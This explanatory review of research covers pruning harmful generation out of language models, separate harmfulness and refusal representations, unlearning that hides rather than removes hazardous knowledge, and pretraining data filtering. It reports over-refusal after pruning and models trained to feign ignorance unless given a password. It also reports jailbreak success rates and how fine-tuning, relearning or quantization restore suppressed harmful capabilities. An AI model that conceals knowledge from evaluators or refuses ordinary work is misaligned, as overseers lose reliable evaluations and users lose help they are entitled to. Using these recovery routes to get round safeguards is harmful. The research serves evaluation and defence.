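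## Can a model lose the ability to produce harm and still recognise it?

Filtering toxic text out of training data can make a model worse at recognising abuse as well as at writing it. A developer could instead let the model learn both skills, then try to remove only the writing. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by pruning three aligned models, which means setting chosen weights to zero. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. After pruning, they gave far fewer harmful answers. The two models tested for recognition could still identify most harmful requests, but they raised more false alarms and often refused to give a verdict.

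### Choosing which weights to remove

The researchers took 412 harmful requests and collected answers to them from a version of each model that could no longer refuse. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers, starting from the loss:

L = −log P(harmful answer | request)

The loss is low when the model gives the harmful answer a high probability. Its gradient with respect to a weight w, written ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. The weight's score is

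score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, so its score is −0.1. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5, which raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer roughly 10% less likely. A negative score therefore marks a weight that helps produce harmful answers. The researchers kept the sign because weights with positive scores hold such answers back, so pruning them would make the model more harmful.

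Some weights with negative scores also matter for ordinary tasks. To spare these, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign, since any weight with a large effect was worth protecting. They pruned a weight only if it ranked near the top for harmful answers (the top 0.004% for Llama) but not for ordinary ones (the top 0.07%).

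That left about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or at most about 80,000 of Llama's 8 billion. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

The researchers tested the models on new requests, using several jailbreaks (methods of getting round a model's refusals). An automatic grader scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for full and specific help. In the hardest test, they disabled refusal and wrote the opening words of a compliant answer, which the model had to continue. Pruning cut Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The smaller pruned Qwen model scored 0.13, and the larger one scored 0.46, so it still gave a good deal of harmful help. Many of the failed answers were repetitive nonsense.

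Pruning worked better against most other attacks. It reduced the scores of all three models by more than 99% when translated requests were combined with a role-playing jailbreak. But Llama remained vulnerable to prompts containing many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. With 256 such exchanges, pruning reduced its score only from 0.43 to 0.24.

### Generating, refusing, explaining and detecting

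Before and after pruning, Orgad and colleagues asked the models to carry out harmful requests, to explain why the requests were harmful, and to answer yes or no to whether a request was harmful. They also counted refusals. The pruned models refused so often that the researchers had to supply the first few words of each reply to measure the other three abilities. For the yes-or-no question, they used the neutral opening "Based on my analysis of this request, the answer is".

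| Measure | Llama 8B: before | Llama 8B: after | Qwen 14B: before | Qwen 14B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful (recall) | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful (false positive rate) | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Refused to carry out harmful requests | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
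| Refused to explain | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Refused to label | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |

The last three rows give refusal rates without the supplied words.

The paper describes explanation and detection as largely preserved, which is fair if they are compared with the collapse in harmful answers, but less so for anyone who wants to use the model as a monitor. Llama went from wrongly flagging 1 in 50 harmless requests to almost 1 in 3, and Qwen began to miss 1 in 10 harmful ones.

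The researchers also did the opposite, pruning weights that hold back harmful answers. Refusals of harmful requests fell to 6% for Llama and 4% for Qwen, and both models gave harmful answers fluently. Neuroscientists call this pattern, in which damage to either ability spares the other, a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than a single dissociation, which might only mean that one ability is more fragile.

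Refusal also occupies a much smaller part of the network than harmful answers do. Pruning refusal weights in five consecutive layers of Llama's 32 disabled refusal as effectively as pruning them in every layer. The weights for harmful answers were more spread out, so pruning had to cover half of Llama's layers to have its full effect, and half wasn't enough for either Qwen model.

Recognition was harder to separate from refusal. After the refusal pruning, Qwen labelled only 63% of harmful requests as harmful. With an older method that removes about 2,600 times as many weights, it labelled 18%, and its explanations stopped making sense. For example, when asked why a request about pirating software was harmful, its answer was that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. A developer who removes refusals to make a monitor more cooperative could also make it worse at recognising and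 explaining harm.

The researchers also could not remove Llama's ability to recognise harm without ruining its general use of language. This suggests that this ability depends on much of the rest of the model, which would make it hard to lose by accident.

### Willingness or knowledge?

When researchers pruned weights they had identified from one type of harm, the model also produced less harmful content of other types. For example, weights that supported answers about malware also supported hate speech and instructions for physical violence, even after the researchers had removed requests that overlapped between categories. Malware and hate speech have few facts in common, so these weights probably don't store the facts. They seem to help more generally with producing answers the model has learned to refuse.

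Alignment training seems to create much of this separation. With Llama's loss on a trivia test limited to five percentage points, pruning reduced harmful answers by 92% in the aligned model and 48% in the base model. The gap was much smaller for the 14B Qwen models, at 96% and 94%, perhaps because the base model already refused many requests.

The researchers also examined successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. They disabled refusal and allowed pruning to lower the trivia score by up to ten points. Pruning reduced harmful answers by 39% in the checkpoint fine-tuned on example answers, and by 94% in the checkpoint from the next stage, direct preference optimisation. Direct preference optimisation may not have caused the difference, because each stage also gave the model more training. Size also mattered, as the researchers couldn't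 separate harmful answers from general ability at all in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Three other results limit what the pruning can achieve.

Fine-tuning a pruned model on just 30 harmful examples largely restored its harmful answers, though some had the right format but little useful content. But 30 examples could hardly have taught the model all it needed to know about malware, violence and fraud, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning.

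Pruned models also responded more cautiously to questions about harmless subjects that resemble forbidden ones. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary questions about financial advice rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models usually answered, but often apologised first.

Finally, Orgad and colleagues tried the same method on factual knowledge, using weights that helped the models answer trivia questions. The models' factual accuracy and their ability to produce harmful answers fell by roughly the same amount. The method could not isolate factual recall in any of the three models. Its success with harmful answers is therefore evidence about how readily and fluently the models give them. It doesn't show that a developer could use the method to remove a model's knowledge of virology.

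### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar separation in models' activations. They compared activations at the last word fragment of the user's request with activations slightly later in the prompt, after the formatting that tells the model to begin its reply.

Harmful requests had similar activations at the earlier point whether or not the model went on to refuse them, but at the later point the activations reflected whether it would refuse. Subtracting one group's average activation from another's, as Karvonen and Marks had done to find a direction for race, gave one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, these two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

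Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations could make a model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model normally answered "No", but it answered "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, which is hard to explain if that direction merely encouraged refusal. It still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction, but this result is less informative because a refusal might also begin with "No".

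Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal judgement of which requests were harmful. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate directions in five families of models. They also found that a model's activations can register harm while it writes a harmful answer, even if they did not when it read the request.

A model's ability to recognise harm seems to come mainly from pretraining. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. Probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the base models, and post-training did not consistently make this easier. But in all 18 pairs, post-training strengthened the later computation that turns a harmful request into a refusal. If recognition does come mainly from pretraining, filtering the pretraining data threatens it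 more than any change a developer makes afterwards to the model's refusals.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for directions in the weights that governed only safety, but found that harmful and helpful fine-tuning changed largely the same directions. This is compatible with the findings of Orgad and colleagues, who picked out individual weights, but it suggests that cruder methods of removing harmful behaviour will damage other abilities.

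### Unlearning facts and unlearning insults

If harmful behaviour and factual knowledge are organised differently in a model, removing them may require different methods. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

To remove dangerous knowledge, they adapted a method that trains a model to produce activations pointing in a random direction whenever it reads hazardous text, while leaving its activations on ordinary text alone. The same approach reduced toxic writing by only 2% to 3%. They then trained probes to find the direction that encoded toxicity in each of nine layers, and fine-tuned the model to minimise

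loss = Σ (hᵢ · rᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the model's activations at layer i after reading a toxic text and rᵢ is the toxicity direction for that layer. The loss is zero when the two are at right angles in every layer. This reduced toxic writing by 6% to 24%.

The gains were modest on a combined score, from 0 to 1, that took general ability into account. The toxicity method raised the four models' scores by 0.02 to 0.09. The knowledge method raised three of the scores by 0.03 to 0.15, but Llama's fell from 0.29 to zero.

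Atil and colleagues measured what the models wrote but did not test whether they could still recognise toxic text. Recognition may suffer because their method removes the signal that a probe uses to detect toxicity. If the method worked perfectly, those probes would stop working. Orgad and colleagues chose weights for their effect on the model's answers, which may be why recognition survived better. A developer who wants to keep a model useful for oversight should therefore check whether an unlearning method removes the signal that probes use or alters the weights that affect the model's answers.

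### A pruned model as a monitor

Suppose a company uses the pruned Llama to screen 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates in the table, it would catch all 100 but flag about 3,170 harmless ones, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct. The original model would catch 99 and wrongly flag 198. The difference in practice would probably be smaller, because the researchers wrote the harmless test requests as counterparts to harmful ones, and most users' questions are easier to classify. The company might also reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability of "yes", but Orgad and colleagues report only the yes-or-no answers, so we can't check this from their results.

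The company would also have to supply the opening words of each verdict, or the monitor would often refuse to give one. Ordinary models already have this problem. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a Claude model grading other models' answers declined to grade 34 out of 800. In early experiments for *AfriGuard* (2026), up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. If the company counted a missing verdict as "harmless", the monitor would be least reliable on harmful requests.

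A probe reads the model's activations directly, so it avoids the problem of refusals. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from their harmfulness direction. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. But *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of data lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on new kinds. Nobody seems to have checked whether such a detector still works on a model pruned by Orgad and colleagues' method.

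Pruning has a clearer benefit when the same model both answers users and decides what to refuse. An outsider who can only send it prompts would usually get less help with harmful tasks, and the model could still recognise most openly harmful requests. But an attacker with a copy of the weights could undo much of the pruning with 30 examples.

The detection test also used blatant requests, such as how to build a bomb, and no disguised ones, such as a dangerous laboratory step phrased as coursework. The pruned models may well have kept the biology they would need to spot such a step, since their scores on the trivia test fell by only about four percentage points. But a trivia test is weak evidence of what they know about virology.

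## Does unlearning remove hazardous knowledge or hide it from testers?

Researchers usually test whether a model knows dangerous virology by asking it multiple-choice questions. Several unlearning methods can reduce the model's score to roughly chance. In many cases, a little further training restores most of the score, which means the knowledge was still in the weights and anyone relying on the test was misled.

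### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The first version had 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The released set has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

A public list of the most dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or is one component of it. They also withheld 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the published ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence, though from only two models, that the public score tracks more dangerous knowledge.

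To score a model, the tester compares the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the highest as its answer. A model therefore can't avoid a question by refusing. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/4

Zephyr 7B, a small open model, answered 65.5% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.3% after. Random guessing would score 25%. Corrected for guessing, the model's scores were about 54% before unlearning and 6% after.

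This calculation assumes that the model uses whatever knowledge it contains. A model that always picks A also scores about 25% if the correct letters are evenly spread. A model that has the answers in its weights but garbles each question before it can retrieve them gets about the same score.

Li and colleagues warned that a high WMDP score doesn't make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. They thought a low score meant the model probably lacked the knowledge. Researchers still often interpret low scores this way. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also judges forgetting by accuracy on the questions.

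### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) came out of the same project and remains one of the most widely used methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). The developer collects some hazardous text, such as biology papers, and some ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model. The developer then chooses one layer of the model and picks a random direction u, of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. Following the description in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), training minimises

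loss = ‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + β‖h(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)‖²

Here h is the altered model's activations at the chosen layer, and h₀ is the frozen copy's. The first term is the squared distance between h and the random target c·u on hazardous text, where c sets the target's distance from the origin. The second is the squared distance between h and h₀ on ordinary text, weighted by β.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, the target was (6, 8) and β was 20. At first, a passage about a pathogen gives (3, 1), so the first term is 3² + 7² = 58, and the second term is zero because no activations have changed yet. Adjusting the weights moves the pathogen passage to (5, 7), which cuts the first term to 2, but it also moves a passage about baking yeast from (2, 2) to (2, 3), which adds 20. Training continues until the yeast passage is back at, say, (2, 2.1), and the total is 2.2.

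If this works, the model's activations for every hazardous passage end up near the same point. The later layers then receive almost the same numbers whichever pathogen the question is about, so they have little information from which to compute the right answer.

The loss does not reward erasing what the weights store. Li and colleagues found that updating three layers was enough, which leaves the other layers unchanged. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that much of the effect comes from noise injected when the model detects a hazardous context. If so, the altered model must still recognise hazardous text in some sense in order to inject the noise.

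The table shows the percentage of questions that two models answered correctly before and after unlearning. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi 34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi 34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

These results are for CUT, the first version of the method. Instead of a random target, it used the difference between the model's activations when told it was a novice at a subject and when told it was an expert.

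After unlearning, Zephyr scored much lower on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material. This loss matters for defence, but the average MMLU score doesn't show it. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

The researchers also trained probes on half the questions to look for hidden knowledge. The probes did only slightly better than chance on the other half, which the researchers took as a sign that CUT had not merely masked the information. But probes read activations, which CUT scrambles, so the result is weak evidence about whether the information remains in the weights.

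### Relearning some of the facts

Testers can look for hidden knowledge more directly by training the model further. But if they retrain it on the deleted facts and it then answers correctly, they may have taught it those facts again.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn the dates of many historical events, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. They used dates that reveal nothing about one another, so retraining on some wouldn't teach the model the others. If the other dates come back too, they must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

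Their definition of removal is strict. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who studied the altered weights would then do no better than someone who had never seen them.

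Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After retraining, the altered models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining. That figure slightly overstates the recovery because models also earn points by guessing. If the original scored 60%, a model that knew nothing would still reach 42% of that score, and a model that reached 88% of it would have about four fifths of the original's knowledge. Most of the knowledge still survived, even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material the model was meant to retain fell to 25%.

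They checked the test on a model that lacked the knowledge and on one that still had it. A model that had never seen a list of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining on some of them, so the test rarely detects knowledge that isn't there. They also taught a model invented birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them using only the second half, so the facts had to remain. Accuracy on these birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

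Two of the methods did much better on birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. Tests built on invented facts may therefore make unlearning seem more durable than it is. (Even on one of those, *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own new method suffers when someone retrains the model.)

Results from 2026 mostly agree. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested a range of well-known methods on Llama 3 8B and found that none could prevent the model from relearning WMDP biology once the researchers had tried enough learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. Retraining at very low rates didn't restore the knowledge, so a tester who tried only a very low rate would have thought the unlearning was durable.

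In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before retraining showed the largest recovery in accuracy afterwards. Zephyr unlearned with RMU regained about 28 percentage points from near chance. But not every recovery reveals hidden hazardous knowledge. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make hazardous text less likely, had damaged Zephyr so badly that it scored 26% on general questions too. Retraining raised that general score to 55%, so part of the apparent relearning was repair of general damage. That damage also made the low hazardous-knowledge score before retraining misleading.

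### Claims of durable removal

Some newer methods appear to hold up. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology from two papers. The Zephyr results come from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), and the others come from *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose method is FDCU. NPO trains a model to treat hazardous answers as the worse of two options, and ELM is another existing method.

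| Model | Unlearning method | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | NPO | 26% | 51% |
| Zephyr 7B | Immunization | 26% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient ascent | 37.6% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | ELM | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Gradient ascent | 36.7% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | FDCU | 30.9% | 31.5% |

With 60 retraining examples, the NPO model reached 63%, close to the 65.5% that Zephyr scored before unlearning. In both papers, the retraining data included part of the material the model was supposed to forget, so some of these gains could be fresh learning, and the two flat results are more impressive.

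The FDCU paper attributes relearning to "spurious suppressors". According to the paper, ordinary unlearning leaves the weights that produce a hazardous answer unchanged and uses previously idle weights to suppress it. Later training disrupts the suppressing weights, and the answer returns. FDCU limits how much unlearning can change weights that did not originally help produce the answer, so it has to alter the ones that did.

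Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, offer a different explanation. They found that common unlearning methods mostly change directions in the model that hazardous and ordinary text share, such as those for "virus" or even "the". Retraining the model changes the same directions, which reverses the unlearning. Their method suppresses the shared directions and edits what is specific to the hazardous text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) takes a similar approach.

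After a model was retrained on separate hazardous examples, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of correct answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five older methods. Knowing how RepSelect worked gave an attacker no advantage. This is good evidence of progress, but the older methods sometimes achieved almost nothing, so we can't use a large multiple to judge how much knowledge was left.

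A score that stays flat during retraining can also mean that the model has become hard to train. Deeb and Roger examined one method designed to resist fine-tuning. After an extensive search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Independent researchers need to test the newest methods in the same way.

### Recovery through compression

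Hidden knowledge can return without anyone trying to recover it. Companies often compress a model before release by storing each weight in 4 bits, which makes it cheaper to run. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one.

Compression can undo some of the changes made by unlearning because it rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. If two neighbouring values are 0.0100 and 0.0108, and unlearning changes a weight from 0.010100 to 0.010102, both numbers round to 0.0100 and the change is lost. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that the typical change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring values. Some changes survive because the weight was close enough to a rounding boundary to round differently after unlearning.

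In tests on WMDP biology, compression raised the accuracy of models unlearned by gradient-based methods by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. An earlier study reported recovery of up to 83%. The methods whose effects survived compression had mostly removed very little knowledge in the first place, lowering accuracy by 1.6 points on average.

Their own method concentrates on about 3% of the weights and enlarges each change until the weight rounds to a different value. After compression, that model's score fell by another 4 points. Surviving compression doesn't show that the unlearning would survive retraining, which is a much stronger attack.

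An evaluator who tests the full-precision model and approves it has therefore tested a different model from the one people will use.

### False assurance

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model like Zephyr. If it does no unlearning, an evaluator sees a biology score of 65.5% and can ask for other safeguards or advise against publication. If the company first applies NPO, the evaluator sees 26% and may conclude that no other safeguards are necessary. But a user who downloads the weights can raise the score to 51% or more by retraining the model briefly, so the unlearning has hidden the knowledge from the evaluator without keeping it from the people the evaluator was worried about.

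The company may not have intended this. If it used the same test to choose its unlearning method, it selected for low scores and is as badly misled as the evaluator.

A claim that the model is unable to help needs stronger evidence. The evaluator should test the compressed version that users will receive, retrain it at many learning rates, and check the results on facts that the retraining did not include. Retraining the original model the same way shows how much knowledge there was to recover, and a test of general ability shows whether unlearning simply broke the model. The evaluator needs many hazardous questions and answers for this work; Deeb and Roger used 785 for each set of facts. Someone responsible for oversight therefore has to keep this material even if the developer deletes it from the model.

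Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what a user might do. Barez and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a model can rebuild a lost ability indirectly, for example by assembling a security exploit from basic programming concepts. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that such questions also don't show how well a model can reason about deleted material that a user pastes back into the prompt.

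Evaluators with access to the weights can look at the mechanism too. Sadhu and colleagues estimate how much each connection in part of the network contributes to hazardous answers, before and after unlearning, and calculate

divergence = Σ|s − s′| / Σ|s|

where s is a connection's original contribution and s′ its new one. If three connections contributed 5, 3 and 2 and now contribute 1, 0 and 1, the divergence is 8/10, or 0.8. A value near zero means that the original mechanism is intact and something else is blocking its output. A high value is harder to interpret, because general damage produces one as well. When they edited a random part of the network of the same size, they still got 0.743, compared with 1.143 for the part they had identified.

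None of these tests can prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger note that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some facts might not reveal the others.

### Traces that an auditor can find

An auditor may at least be able to tell that someone has altered a model. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning leaves persistent "fingerprints" in a model's answers and internal activations. They could detect these even in answers to prompts unrelated to the forgotten subject.

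In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained models to feign ignorance of a subject, such as athletes or wars, unless the user supplied a password. They then asked both these models and honest ones for short stories on unrelated themes, and trained a classifier to tell from the stories which models were concealing knowledge. The classifier was right more than 95% of the time, even on models and subjects it had not seen in training. The concealing models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more.

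Concealment was much harder to detect when a hidden prompt merely told the model to feign ignorance. The classifier then did no better than chance on models with 70 billion parameters or more. Ashok and colleagues therefore want auditors to have the weights, so that they can run the model without a hidden prompt.

These traces suggest that someone has tampered with the model, but they don't show whether the knowledge is still there. An auditor who finds one has a good reason to run a relearning test. The traces that Ashok and colleagues found seem to come largely from damage to the model's writing, so unlearning methods that do less damage may leave fainter traces. Traces could also help adversaries. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, warn that an adversary may be able to infer what a developer removed even without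 retrieving it.

### Is suppression good enough?

Bogen and colleagues doubt that better unlearning methods would settle the matter. A model may infer what a document said without having been trained on it. High-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few people would want a model with no knowledge of chemistry. Whether an answer is dangerous also depends on the user, who may need only one harmless-looking detail to complete a recipe found elsewhere.

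They add that a filter has to recognise what it blocks, so a developer may be able to remove knowledge of Spiderman from the image-generating model but not from the whole system, which includes the filter. The same applies to knowledge of dangerous biology.

Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning may also weaken defence. Security professionals need to understand the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, and so does a model that writes software. If a developer removes that understanding, the model may fail to notice similar vulnerabilities in its own code. They did not test this, but Zephyr's losses in introductory virology and computer security suggest that current methods do remove defensive knowledge as well as hazardous knowledge. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be only one part of a safety system.

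Defenders of unlearning can accept most of this and still argue that safety may not require removal. Deeb and Roger say that it may be enough to make information sufficiently hard to reach. Li and colleagues designed their method mainly for companies that keep their model weights private and let most users only send prompts. In their small test, an automated attack succeeded against the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. Finding hazardous examples, retraining a model and checking the results also takes an attacker more work than sending a prompt.

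The value of unlearning depends on what access people have. It is a reasonable defence against people who can only prompt the model, though Deeb and Roger cite work in which hand-written jailbreaks extracted hazardous information from a model unlearned with RMU. It is much weaker if anyone can download the weights, or if the company lets customers fine-tune the model without checking their data. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which training on even a small amount of harmless, unrelated data restored hazardous knowledge.

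The reply also changes what a developer can honestly claim. Deeb and Roger ask developers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or make it harder to access. If it is meant to make access harder, the useful figure is how difficult the information is to recover, such as the number of examples and the amount of training required. A score of 26% doesn't measure this. Bogen and colleagues suggest that regulators judge developers by whether they made reasonable efforts, since no method will give perfect results.

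Li and colleagues propose giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security testers. Defenders would keep the knowledge they need, and an evaluator with access to both models could measure how much of that knowledge the public version still contains.

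## Is a model that never learned hazardous material easier to oversee?

Deleting hazardous documents before training makes a model easier to test, but may make it worse at recognising danger. If a model was never trained on material about a pathogen, a low score on questions about it probably means the model lacks that knowledge, whereas unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, often leaves it in the weights. But a user can still paste hazardous material into the prompt, and the model may not recognise it as hazardous.

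Much of the evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same text with documents related to biological threats removed.

### Filtering with a word list and a classifier

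Training collections contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, so the researchers began with a word search, which needs little computing power. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the biology that WMDP covers, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents were not flagged.

A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, could then select which flagged documents to delete. For example, it should keep a notice that mentions pathogens while telling people to cover their coughs. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

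Each model was trained first on 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and more specialised text. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter was the same in the first stage but used the classifier in the second, where it deleted 4.96%. So almost half of what the strong filter deleted in the second stage was text the classifier rated harmless. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to miss as little hazardous text as possible.

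### Scores before and after

The unfiltered model answered about 50% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question itself, which left 868. For the second, a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, they showed the model one answer at a time and measured the probability it assigned to each.

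The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze test. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. They showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects other than biology.

The filtered models may have done better on multiple choice because they had learned tricks for that format. When the researchers tampered with the models' activations to draw out correct answers, multiple-choice scores rose but cloze scores did not. The researchers also added deliberately false biology to the training data to suppress the knowledge further, but this often raised the scores. False biology can't teach correct facts, so they suspect it made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. An ordinary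 multiple-choice test can therefore make a filtered model seem to know more than it does, although it often makes an unlearned model seem to know less.

### Retraining a filtered model

The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 hazardous documents for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. A company that adapts a published model is therefore less likely to restore hazardous knowledge by accident if the developer filtered the training data.

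This is not much protection in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two powerful chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the real obstacle would be finding good documents to train on, since even the harmless substitutes in WMDP were expensive to produce.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a much smaller advantage for deleting documents. They removed medicine, as a safe stand-in for hazardous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much as a model trained on the unfiltered data and then put through RMU, an unlearning method.

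Removing individual medical tokens worked far better than removing whole documents, because a token filter can cut a sentence about a drug from an article on something else, which a document filter would miss, and keep the rest. The largest token-filtered model was as bad at medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for the document filter. Restoring the medical knowledge after token filtering also took 13 times as much retraining as after RMU.

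The two studies differ in subject, model size and measure of success, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that durability depends heavily on how much the filter misses. Developers can also combine filtering with other training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text while repeatedly pushing it away from medical knowledge. At a billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as much retraining to acquire that knowledge as one trained on filtered text alone.

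These results make it easier to trust a test that finds a model ignorant of hazardous material. An evaluator can inspect the filter as well as the score, and can retrain the model to measure how much training it needs to learn the material. The evaluator still has to run the tests, because a developer can't be sure that the filter removed the right material. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities.

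An unfiltered model is also useful for comparison. Researchers improved some of the potentially dangerous abilities of the genome model Evo 2 by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that we don't know how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. So we can't tell how much protection the filter gave.

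### Giving the model the missing information

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model could use hazardous information placed in its prompt. They had a Claude model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were supposed to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial for anyone who had it. The researchers asked each question both without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

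Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book test. Circuit breaking, by contrast, kept models from answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking worked well together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

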